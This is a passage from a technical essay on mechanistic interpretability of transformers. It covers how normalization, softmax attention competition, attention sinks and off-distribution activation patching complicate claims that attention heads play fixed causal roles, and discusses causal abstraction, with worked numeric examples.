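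Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. On filtered text from the Pile, the models without normalization had a loss 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best version with it, and longer training did not close the gap to comparably trained models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports an increase in loss of only 0.0087 from replacing all 25 normalization steps in a model of similar size that uses sparsemax, an alternative to softmax.

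In GPT-2 small without normalization, the two ways of computing a head's direct effect agree exactly. But the main experiments in these studies do not measure self-repair, so it is unclear how much of it would remain without normalization. The results with frozen scales suggest that backup heads would still respond to ablation. A good test would be to remove normalization from a Pythia model and ablate heads in its last layer, where self-repair should then disappear completely.

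Results from these networks may not apply to the originals, because the extra training changes more than the scale. In ordinary GPT-2 models, the residual stream vector at the first token is usually almost ten times as long as at other positions. This difference largely disappears in the models without normalization.

The models without normalization are also overconfident. GPT-2 medium has a few "confidence neurons" in its last MLP layer, which write large vectors to the residual stream but affect all logits about equally. Raising every logit by the same amount does not change the probabilities, but lengthening the residual stream does, because the final normalization then divides by a larger scale. If two tokens have logits of 4 and 2, the odds between them are about 7.4 to 1. Doubling the scale halves both logits and lowers the odds to 2.7 to 1. When Baroni and colleagues ablated three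 of these neurons, the loss rose in the original model but did not change in the one without normalization.

### A failure of modularity or a missing variable

Adding the scale to the causal model as a variable of its own gives two equations for the final step:

*S* = size of the sum of all components' outputs
logit = (sum of what all components write towards the token) / *S*

Ablating a head changes the value of *S* but leaves both equations unchanged. An experimenter can also set *S* directly by freezing the scale at 10, which is the intervention do(*S* = 10). The shared divisor is therefore compatible with modularity in Woodward's sense. The shorter description, in which each component's contribution is always divided by 10, is not modular, because the 10 depends on the equation for *S*, just as the 7 in *Z* = 7*X* depends on another equation.

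*S* varies from token to token and depends on what the components write, which is a reason to include it in the causal model rather than treat it as part of the network's design. Cartwright argued that the bolts in the toaster are part of its design, but they do not vary while the toaster is working. The confidence neurons are a further reason to include *S*, because they affect the output mainly through it.

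If the causal graph includes the final normalization scale *S*, every component that writes at a position has an arrow to *S* there, and *S* has an arrow to every logit. The other 24 normalization steps in GPT-2 small need variables too. The model is still modular, but these arrows connect nearly all the components, which makes it hard to explain a behaviour with a small circuit.

Role invariance fails when *S* is free to change, but the final normalization breaks it in a simple way. It multiplies all contributions by the same factor, so the ratio between any two heads' contributions stays the same. Earlier normalization steps have no such simple effect, because their outputs pass through attention layers or neurons. The failure can also be small in practice. When Kadu and colleagues fixed a name mover's output and changed an S-inhibition head, the name mover's effect typically changed by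 less than 3%, including any change due to the final scale.

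## Competition within softmax attention

A normalization step divides everything at one position by a shared number. Softmax attention has a shared divisor too, but it covers the positions that a single head reads. The head first computes a score for each position, which is the dot product of its query with that position's key, rescaled by a constant. If the scores are *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the weight on position *i* is

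*w*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + …)

Dividing by the total makes the weights sum to 1. It also makes every weight depend on every score, as the derivatives show:

∂*w*ᵢ/∂*s*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ(1 − *w*ᵢ)
∂*w*ᵢ/∂*s*ⱼ = −*w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ for *j* ≠ *i*

The derivative of *w*ᵢ with respect to the score of another position *j* is −*w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ. This is always negative, so raising one position's score lowers the weight on every other position. *Sigmoid Self-Attention is Better than Softmax Self-Attention* (2025) describes this as competition among tokens. Dividing the derivative by *w*ᵢ leaves −*w*ⱼ, so a small change in position *j*'s score changes all the other weights by the same percentage, and this percentage is larger when *w*ⱼ is larger.

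Suppose a head reads three positions with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first score drops to 0, the total drops to 4.72 and the weights become 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The second position's weight has more than doubled, although its key, its score and the head's query have not changed. The ratio between the second and third weights is still 2.72, because both are divided by the same total.

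### How an ablation changes what a head copies

Positions compete for attention weight only within a single head. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes standard attention as giving each head its own query, key and value matrices and its own softmax. Name movers 9.6 and 9.9, which are in the same layer, can therefore both give "Mary" most of their weight, and ablating one does not change the other's weights. Ablating a component in an earlier layer can change a head's weights, because the component's output feeds into that head's queries and keys.

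Suppose the three positions in the example hold "John", "Mary" and "store". Suppose also that an earlier head writes a marker at "John" that raises that position's score from 0 to 2, and that the later head would add 1 to the logit of "Mary" if it gave the "Mary" position all its weight. In the intact network, the later head adds 0.24 by reading "Mary". When the experimenter ablates the earlier head, the later head adds 0.58, although nothing stored at "Mary" has changed. Role invariance therefore fails, even though equation invariance still holds.

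The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit may work partly by lowering a name mover's attention score for "John", which raises its attention weight on "Mary" even if the score for "Mary" stays the same. But because these heads act through the query, they can affect the scores of all positions at once.

The size of this effect depends on the weight of the removed position. Removing a position with a weight of 0.01 raises the other weights by only about 1%, but removing one with a weight of 0.8 multiplies them by five. Many heads in language models have a position with that much weight.

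### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a position that receives a large share of a head's attention although it carries little information. It is usually the first token, which in many models is a special marker for the beginning of the sequence. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) reports that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt goes to this marker in Llama 3.1 405B. The share of heads that gave the marker an average weight of at least 0.8 was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter version of the model and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter version.

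A sink lets a head do nothing. The weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy cannot set them all to zero, but it can put them on a position whose value vector (what the head would copy from there) is close to zero. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the marker. In their example, the marker has the smallest value vector.

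*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax models need an attention sink for some tasks. In the task it studies, a model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. As a single-layer softmax model's error approaches zero, its attention weight on the first token must approach 1 at every position except the trigger. ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to sum to 1, can solve the task perfectly with no weight on the first token.

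*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) disputes that softmax causes attention sinks. It attributes them to a layer that makes the first token's activations extremely large, so that its keys are nearly the same in every prompt. But when Qiu and colleagues added a gate to the value vectors, the average largest activation fell from 1053 to 125 and the first token still received 29.7% of the attention. Both explanations may also be correct, since the sum-to-one constraint could cause a network to form a sink and large activations could be the mechanism.

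### What happens when someone disturbs a sink

Suppose a head's weights are 0.80 on the sink and 0.15 and 0.05 on two other positions. If an experimenter sets the sink's value vector to zero, the weights stay the same, and the output hardly changes if that vector was already small. If the experimenter instead removes the sink from the softmax, the other weights become 0.75 and 0.25. A head that should be nearly inactive then writes five times as much from those two positions.

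*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) compared these two interventions in vision transformers, which process image patches instead of words. For sinks with small value vectors, zeroing the value had little effect on the final layer, whereas removing the attention to the sink was disruptive. The same models also contain sinks with value vectors of ordinary size, which send shared information to many positions. Removing the contribution of one of these sinks changes the final layer, so a large attention weight on one position does not show that a head is inactive.

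*Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses a milder intervention that adds log η to the sink's score, which multiplies its exponential by η. With η = 0.5, the weights in the example become 0.67, 0.25 and 0.08. The ratio between the last two is still 3 to 1, but both have grown by two-thirds.

Changes earlier in the network can also alter a sink's weight. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found that the first position in GPT-2 small received an average weight of 0.563 across most of the later layers. When they replaced the vector that marks the first position with the one for the second, this weight fell to 0.017, so the combined weight on all other positions must have risen from 0.437 to 0.983. Skipping every MLP layer reduced the first position's weight to 0.283, while deleting the first token's identity hardly affected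 it. These interventions act early enough to also change what later heads read from other positions, so competition is not their only effect.

Removing the first token can be very damaging. Barbero and colleagues trained a small language model with the marker always in first place. Removing the marker reduced the share of heads with a sink from 91% to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Part of this damage may have occurred because the model had never seen input without the marker. In Gemma 7B, removing the marker spread attention more evenly, and changing one word, such as "greatest" to "best", then had a larger effect on the representations of other tokens.

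However, moving attention away from a sink does not always change the answer. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) shifted the sinks' weight to other parts of an image, in proportion to the weight each part already had. In Qwen3-VL-8B, attention to the target rose by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy stayed about the same.

### Designs that weaken the competition

Several designs relax the requirement that a head's attention weights sum to 1. The table applies them to the earlier example, in which the first score drops from 2 to 0. For gated attention, it shows the weights multiplied by a gate value of 0.5.

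| Design | Scores 2, 1, 0 | Scores 0, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 |
| Softmax with 1 added to the divisor | 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 | 0.17, 0.48, 0.17 |
| Gated softmax | 0.33, 0.12, 0.05 | 0.11, 0.29, 0.11 |
| Sigmoid | 0.71, 0.48, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.48, 0.25 |

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 proposal by Miller to add a constant to the divisor, which lets all the weights approach zero together. Some models learn a similar term during training. This term does not always replace the ordinary sink. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports that the first token in DeepSeek-V4 can still receive substantial attention. Even with the added constant, the positions share a divisor, so the second weight in the table more than doubles.

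Only sigmoid attention removes the competition. It computes each weight from that position's score alone:

*w*ᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*ᵢ − *b*))

*Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends setting *b* to −log *n* for a sequence of *n* tokens, which keeps the output from growing with length. In language models with a billion parameters and sequences of 2,048 tokens, sigmoid attention had an average benchmark score of 49.5%, against 49.4% for softmax. With sequences twice as long, training with sigmoid attention was slightly unstable, and it scored 48.2%, against 49.2% for softmax. An extra normalization of the attention output fixed this, and sigmoid then scored 50.2%, against 49.4% for softmax. At 7 billion parameters, with the same normalization, sigmoid scored 59.6% and softmax 59.0%.

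That fix brings back some of the coupling, because the extra step divides by a size that depends on what the heads read at every position.

Gated attention keeps the softmax but multiplies the head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the stream at the head's own position. A head's output can then be near zero without a sink. In the 15-billion-parameter models that Qiu and colleagues trained, the best gate reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% and lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 6.03 to 5.76. In a smaller model adapted to read 128,000 tokens, the score on a long-context benchmark was 58.8 with the gate and 31.7 without it.

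These results may not carry over to every model. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) tested models of about a million parameters and did not reproduce the reduction, though it reports that the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 uses gates in its full-attention layers. In vision transformers, Fesser and colleagues found that gating eliminated the sinks that let a head do nothing but increased the sinks that spread shared information.

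Gating might increase competition between informative positions. Suppose a head puts an attention weight of 0.8 on a sink and 0.1 each on *A* and *B*. Raising *A*'s score by 0.1 lowers *B*'s weight by about 1%, because most of what *A* gains comes from the sink. A gated head can produce the same output with weights of 0.5 on *A* and *B* and a gate of 0.2. In that head, the same change in *A*'s score lowers *B*'s contribution by 5%.

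We would need a direct test to know whether trained gated models behave this way, because benchmark scores and attention shares don't show whether components keep their roles when others change. Sigmoid attention removes one reason for roles to change, but its attention scores still depend on the outputs of earlier components.

### Freezing attention patterns

Researchers who trace circuits often avoid the problem by freezing each head's attention weights at their values on the prompt under study. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) does this to build attribution graphs, which show how parts of a model influenced one another on a single prompt. Most nodes in these graphs are features, which are units trained to imitate the MLP layers. These features often correspond to recognizable concepts. With attention weights and normalization scales frozen, the direct effects of features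 on one another are linear, so the input to each feature is a simple sum.

This additivity comes from freezing the attention weights. In the example with "John" and "Mary", a frozen analysis would predict that the later head still adds 0.24 after the ablation, but it actually adds 0.58. Frozen weights show what information a head moved but not why, so the graph leaves out every component that acts by directing attention.

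The omitted part can be the most important one. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The attribution graph shows that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that the attention heads found it because it followed "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model chose that option. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" for cases like these.

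Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, recover part of what is missing. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, each of which is a sum of feature contributions plus a remainder. Multiplying out the sums splits the score into terms, each pairing one feature at the reading position with one at the position being read. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph.

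In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues calculated these heads' scores without the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally", the model predicted generic aunts' names instead. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits scores into features in Llama and Qwen models. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* uses a single forward pass to find the signals that cause a head to attend from one token to another.

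A position's attention weight depends on the scores at every position, so explaining its own score is not enough to explain its weight. In the three-position example, the second position's score is 1 both before and after the change, so splitting it into terms cannot explain why its weight rose from 0.24 to 0.58. The weight rose because the first position's score fell. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their method provides the terms for every position, but a researcher still has to find the important competitors by hand.

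Freezing attention patterns can also hide compensation by later heads. To change the model's answer in the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough. They suspect that the difference is due to the Hydra effect, in which later heads compensate for changes to earlier ones.

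## Whether a measured effect carries over when another component changes

To test whether a head has role invariance, a researcher has to measure its effect with another head in at least two different states. Activation patching usually changes one component at a time, so it omits the runs needed for this test. Kadu and colleagues worked out what single-component patching can miss, then carried out the missing runs on part of the IOI circuit.

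### Two hypotheses that fit every single patch

Suppose head *A* feeds head *B*, and one number describes each head's output. On the prompt under study *A* outputs 1, and *B* computes *b* = 2*a*, so it outputs 2. A researcher is considering two hypotheses about how the model's output depends on the two heads:

*Y* = *a* + *b*
*Y* = *a* + *b* + (*a* − 1)(*b* − 2*a*)

When the researcher patches *A*, *B* recomputes, so *b* − 2*a* is zero. When they patch *B*, *A* stays at 1, so *a* − 1 is zero. The extra term therefore vanishes under every patch of a single head, however many replacement values the researcher tries. The hypotheses disagree only when both outputs are set:

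| Intervention | (*a*, *b*) | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2) | 3 | 3 |
| *A* set to 0, *B* recomputes | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| *B* set to 3 | (1, 3) | 4 | 4 |
| *A* set to 0, *B* held at 2 | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| *A* set to 0, *B* set to 3 | (0, 3) | 3 | 0 |

Under the first hypothesis, raising *B* from 2 to 3 always adds 1. Under the second, it adds 1 when *A* is at 1 and nothing when *A* is at 0. The researcher can't determine from single patches which is true.

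Patching *A* while holding *B* at its clean output, as one does to measure a direct effect, detects this rival. But patching *A* only in this way misses a different term, (*a* − 1)(*b* − 2). Even running both versions misses (*a* − 1)(*b* − 2*a*)(*b* − 2), which is zero in all of these experiments.

### What can hide behind different connections

The minimum complexity of a hidden term depends on how *B* responds to *A*. Kadu and colleagues prove this for idealized connections, assuming the rival hypotheses are polynomials in *a* and *b*.

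If the connection is affine, *B* moves along a straight line as *A* changes. An expression like *b* − 2*a* is zero along that line, and multiplying it by *a* − 1 gives a hidden term of degree 2. If *B* receives *A* through a normalization step, it moves along a curve, and the lowest-degree polynomial that is zero along the curve has degree 4, so hidden terms start at degree 5. A softmax or a gate involves exponentials, and no polynomial is zero along the resulting curve, so no term in this class can be hidden. Single patches are therefore more informative when the connection is more nonlinear, because *A* and *B* then take more varied combinations of values.

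With affine connections, single patches leave more of the polynomial undetermined as the number of heads grows. For two heads, a cubic polynomial has ten coefficients, and single patches impose only seven independent constraints on them, leaving 30.0% of the degrees of freedom undetermined. For five heads, they impose 16 constraints on 56 coefficients, leaving 71.4% undetermined. Testing every combination of four values per head would determine all the coefficients, but five heads would require 1,024 tests.

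These proofs assume that a researcher can measure every point on the curve without noise. In practice, when the curve is nearly straight, some terms are so small that they are hard to detect.

Kadu and colleagues looked for this problem in 185 runs of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, covering five tasks. Each run patched two attention layers, singly and jointly, and reduced each layer's output to one number. In every run, single patches could in principle distinguish all the cubic hypotheses. The researchers estimated the counterpart of (*a* − 1)(*b* − 2*a*) from the recorded activations and calculated how large it would be at the states reached by single and joint patching. In 171 runs, its mean square was over ten times larger under joint patching than under single patching, so its typical size was more than three times larger. In 180 runs, joint patching had a greater advantage for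 this term than for 95% of randomly chosen terms.

The runs share prompts and tasks, and Kadu and colleagues chose the analysis after inspecting the data. The result also concerns how visible an interaction would be if the model had one. Testing whether a model has one requires a different experiment.

### A direct test on the IOI circuit

That experiment measures the effect of *B* twice, with *A* clean and with *A* changed, and subtracts:

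change in effect = [*Y*(*A* changed, *B* replaced) − *Y*(*A* changed, *B* clean)] − [*Y*(*A* clean, *B* replaced) − *Y*(*A* clean, *B* clean)]

In the example, with *A* changed to 0 and *B* replaced by 3, the formula gives (3 − 2) − (4 − 3) = 0 under the first hypothesis and (0 − 0) − (4 − 3) = −1 under the second. It has the same form as the interaction between a component and its bypass, but here it applies to two particular heads. It needs two runs that single patching omits. In both, the experimenter changes *A* and controls the output of *B*.

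Kadu and colleagues applied the test to GPT-2 small, pairing each of the four S-inhibition heads with each of the three name movers on three prompts. This gave 31 usable runs, each with 256 combinations of replacement outputs. In the median run, changing the S-inhibition head changed the name mover's effect by 2.62% of its typical size (root mean square over the 256 combinations). The largest change within each run had a median of 17.4%.

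A cubic model fitted to the single patches predicted these changes with an error of 7.45 logits in the median run, compared with 0.010 for predicting no change. The model matched the states it was trained on but failed at the joint ones, much as the worked example suggests it might.

For a replication, Kadu and colleagues preregistered their criteria and used 24 new prompts, three from each of eight sentence templates. The median change had to be below 0.10 logits and below 1% of the full range of the name mover's effect across all replacement outputs. All eight templates met both criteria, with medians from 0.007 to 0.018 logits and from 0.52% to 0.88% of the range. The first criterion was lenient because its limit was more than ten times the original result. The second was more informative, although 1% of the full range is about 6.5% of the typical effect.

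This is good evidence for role invariance in one respect, because the test measures the property directly. The formula gives zero exactly when the name mover's effect is the same in both states. It does not require a fitted model or summarize a head by one number. A researcher who reused the name mover's effect after changing one S-inhibition head would usually make only a small error.

Kadu and colleagues nevertheless call the result exploratory. They chose the analysis and set the size limits after seeing the first data, and their registered plan also required meeting a third criterion, a comparison with four early heads that have no known role in the task. Changing those heads altered the name movers' effects so little that the difference was clearly above numerical noise in only 111 of 268 runs, compared with all 281 runs for the S-inhibition heads, so the comparison was unresolved. It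 would have shown whether S-inhibition heads alter the effect more than unrelated heads do, so its failure gives little reason to doubt that the change is small.

A more serious limitation is that the experimenters forced the name mover's output, so they tested only the forced version of role invariance. S-inhibition heads act mainly by changing what the name movers write, and forcing the output excludes that route.

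Even when a head's output is fixed, an effect that barely changes when one S-inhibition head changes can still change substantially when the rest of the network does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues fixed the output of name mover 9.9 in their interaction measurements and found that the head lost most of its effect when the rest of the network was in its clean state.

### States that no prompt produces

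A head's effect may also change because the experiment puts the network into a state that never occurs in ordinary use. Zero ablation is a likely cause, since it can reverse a neuron's signal, as in the true-or-false experiments.

Taking replacement values from real prompts does not fully solve the problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose that the activations a network produces for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin and therefore outside the disc. The network does not produce this combination for that class, even though each coordinate comes from an activation it does produce. Grant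 and colleagues also found that three common methods of intervening on language models moved activations away from their natural distribution.

Such a departure is harmless if later parts of the network ignore it. It can mislead if it activates a hidden pathway, which is any part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under the intervention. Grant and colleagues construct one with a unit that outputs

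max(0, *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄)

The network answers "A" if any of its units is active. Inputs of class A produce the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). This unit outputs 0 for all four patterns, and other units recognize class A.

To turn B into A, an experimenter adds the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B activation becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit outputs 0.5. The answer changes to "A" as intended, but only because of a unit that never contributes when the network answers "A" without the patch. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that the patch had worked through the network's usual mechanism.

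A patch can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of this network, the patched state still gives "A" in some contexts, but in others it gives "C", which no natural activation would produce there. An effect measured in the first kind of context would not carry over to the second.

Grant and colleagues have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones, and they argue that the distinction depends on the claim being made. An intervention that works by an unusual route may be acceptable for testing whether the output can be controlled, but it is a problem for learning how the network normally produces its answer.

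### Dormant pathways

Much of this concern goes back to Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, who studied patches that replace only one direction within a component's activation. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input:

*h* = (*x*, 0, *x*)
*y* = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃

The first hidden value has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. The third carries the signal. If the input is 1 and we patch in the activation for an input of 5, but only along the direction that combines *h*₁ and *h*₂ equally, the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has the same effect on the output as changing the input to 5, although the third value, which normally carries the signal, is still 1.

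Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They looked for a representation of the names' position in the IOI task using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a desired output. They found a direction in the layer 8 MLP, which matters little to the circuit, and patching along it lowered the logit difference by 46.7%. Patching the whole MLP activation raised the logit difference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5%. They call this an interpretability illusion because the direction appears to carry information that the MLP does not normally contribute.

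Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject that label. They apply the same removal test to the copying network's third hidden value, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the genuine carrier of the signal. Only 20% of its effect remains, so the output moves from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. A correct explanation can therefore fail the test. Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the patch made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues think the logit difference is a better measure, because several components carry the position signal and patching only one would rarely change the answer.

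The objection to the removal test is convincing, but it does not explain why one direction has a large effect when the whole activation has almost none. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the activation has an opposing effect. For the MLP, this would mean that the rest of the activation raises the logit difference by about 55%. Tanyel and Ayvaz also show that training objectives that reward a larger effect select directions whose effect exceeds that of the whole activation. When they instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared.

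Makelov and colleagues mention an equivalent description, in which two directions in the MLP both carry the information and cancel each other out. They doubt that so many MLP layers would contain such pairs. Under either description, the 46.7% effect was measured by changing one direction while the rest of the activation stayed fixed. It does not carry over to a real prompt with the names in the other order, because there the rest of the activation changes too.

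Hidden pathways seem to be a smaller problem for patches that replace a whole activation. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models and could switch them off to see which interventions depended on them. An activation's distance from natural ones was a poor indicator of whether a patch depended on a planted pathway. On a task about gendered pronouns, patches that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than patches that succeeded without one.

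Liu and Chen therefore used another test, which restricts later neurons to their usual ranges and measures how much of the answer's margin disappears. In unmodified models, no successful patch of a whole residual stream vector lost more than a typical margin, and at most 0.8% of successes did under the other standard interventions. This suggests that successes rarely depend on driving neurons outside their usual ranges. But the test detected at most 2.6% of planted cases in which each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

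### Invariance over a range

Testing role invariance requires combinations of values that single patches do not produce. The worked example requires a state like (0, 2), but without intervention the network always returns to *b* = 2*a* on that prompt. Another prompt might produce (0, 2), but possibly none does, so a critic could dismiss any change in a head's effect as an artifact of the unnatural state.

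Woodward's view that a relation can be invariant over a limited range suggests that it is better to ask in which states the effect stays the same. *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (Woodward, 2000) distinguishes interventions on the variables in a relation from changes in background conditions. If the relation is a name mover's effect on the model's output, replacing the name mover's output is an intervention on a variable, and changing an S-inhibition head is a change in the background. In The Brains Blog's *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation*, Woodward gives the example of dropping a piece of paper from a tall building. The drop causes the paper to land at a particular spot, but a slightly different wind would have taken it elsewhere. Relations that depend less on their background are more "exportable" to new situations. Likewise, a head's effect can be real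 in the state where it was measured but a poor guide to its effect in other states.

The name movers were tested only on IOI prompts, with one S-inhibition head changed at a time. Each replacement output lay on the line through the head's clean output and its output on another prompt, either between the two or past one of them by up to half the distance between them. The result may not carry over to zero ablation or to changing all four S-inhibition heads together.

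The choice of range can also distort comparisons between experiments. When Kadu and colleagues used the extended line for single patches but not for joint ones, joint patching appeared to have its own blind spot in 105 of the 185 runs. When they used the same range for both, the number fell to nine.

The right range depends on how the measured effect will be used. Someone who plans to delete a head from a model needs to know how the others behave after the deletion, even if no prompt would produce that state. A researcher who wants to explain the model's answers to ordinary prompts could instead take both heads' replacement outputs from the same second prompt, so that the two outputs at least occur together in ordinary use.

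## Whether modularity survives abstraction

Testing a head's effect over a range of states takes a lot of work, and few people would accept the resulting list of numbers as an explanation. Researchers usually offer a simpler causal model instead, with a few variables such as "which name occurs twice" and a rule for how they determine the answer. When an experimenter overwrites an activation, the network's own equations stay the same, but the simple model's rule may no longer hold.

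### Simplifying and intervening in either order

Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed causal model and a simple one. It uses two maps. The first, τ, turns states of the detailed model into states of the simple one, and the second, ω, does the same for interventions. The simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

τ(detailed model after *i*) = simple model after ω(*i*)

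Intervening on the network and then simplifying the result must therefore give the same answer as simplifying first and then intervening. Paul Rubenstein and colleagues introduced this condition in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), and they call a relation that meets it an exact transformation. They also require ω, which maps each intervention on the network to its counterpart in the simplified model, to preserve order. If intervention A includes all the settings of intervention B and adds some, A's counterpart must include all the settings of B's counterpart.

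In 2019 Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined a stricter relation, constructive abstraction, in which each variable in the simple model has its own group of low-level variables. No two groups overlap, and any remaining low-level variables have no counterpart in the simple model.

A small network, adapted from one that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, meets the condition. Its input is two pairs of digits, each 0 or 1, and it has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. The simple model checks the first pair, checks the second, and compares the two results. The network computes *a* = |*x*₁ − *x*₂| and *b* = |*x*₃ − *x*₄|, and answers "yes" if

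|*a* − *b*| − 0.99(*a* + *b*)

is zero or less. For the pairs (1, 1) and (0, 1), *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, so the result is 0.01 and the answer is "no". Now the experimenter overwrites *a* with its value on an input whose first pair is (1, 0). The result becomes −1.98 and the answer "yes". The simple model agrees, because neither pair now counts as matching.

The agreement can fail when the experimenter sets *a* to a value that no input produces. If *a* is set to 0.001, for example, the result is about 0.008 and the answer is "no", but a map that treats every nonzero *a* as a mismatch would predict "yes". Geiger and colleagues avoid such cases by leaving the map undefined for values that no input produces. A claim of abstraction therefore always depends on a choice of interventions.

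### A rule that holds on every input

For a case where the simple model fails, let *T* be 0 or 1 and let

*N* = *T*
*K* = *T*(1 − *N*)
*Y* = *N* + *K*

We can think of *T* as whether the prompt calls for a name, *N* as a name mover and *K* as a backup head. In the intact system, *K* is always 0, so the rule *Y* = *N* holds on every input.

| *T* | Intervention | *N* | *K* | *Y* | *Y* according to *Y* = *N* |
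|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | do(*N* = 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | do(*N* = 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, *K* makes up for the loss of *N*, much as *r* did for *c* in the earlier example. The low-level system is modular, but the rule *Y* = *N* is not. Substituting the equation for *K* into the one for *Y* gives *Y* = *N* + *T*(1 − *N*), which reduces to *Y* = *N* when *N* equals *T*. The rule therefore depends on the equation for *N*, which an intervention on *N* removes.

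One way to repair the simple model is to drop *K* but keep its influence by adding an arrow from *T* to *Y*. Geiger and colleagues call this marginalization, which means removing a variable and linking its causes directly to its effects. The other way is to merge *N* and *K* into a single variable, *M* = *N* + *K*.

| Simple model | Setting *T* | Setting *N* alone | Setting *N* and *K* together |
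|---|---|---|---|
| *N* = *T*, *Y* = *N* | Correct | Wrong for *N* = 0 when *T* = 1 | Not covered |
| *N* = *T*, *Y* = *N* + *T*(1 − *N*) | Correct | Correct | Not covered |
| *M* = *T*, *Y* = *M* | Correct | Not covered | Correct |

Both repaired models are modular for the interventions they cover, but neither supports the original explanation, in which *N* alone determines the answer. In the first, the prompt also affects the output through another path. In the second, *N* and *K* jointly determine the output, and the model can't predict the result of ablating *N*.

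### One setting, several interventions

Merging variables can also make the effect of an intervention ambiguous. In 2004 Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines illustrated this with total cholesterol, the sum of low-density (LDL) and high-density (HDL) cholesterol. In their example, LDL promotes heart disease and HDL protects against it, so the effect of changing the total depends on how much each type changes.

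Suppose a risk score equals LDL minus HDL, and a patient has an LDL of 120 and an HDL of 60. The total is 180 and the score is 60. A doctor can raise the total to 200 in several ways:

| Change | LDL | HDL | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in LDL | 140 | 60 | 80 |
| Half in each | 130 | 70 | 60 |
| All in HDL | 120 | 80 | 40 |

All three changes correspond to the high-level intervention do(total = 200), but their results differ, so no equation that computes the score from the total alone can match them all. Such an equation can still fit data from untreated patients perfectly if LDL is twice HDL in every one of them, because the score is then always a third of the total. That equation predicts 66.7 for a total of 200, which is correct only for a treatment that preserves the ratio.

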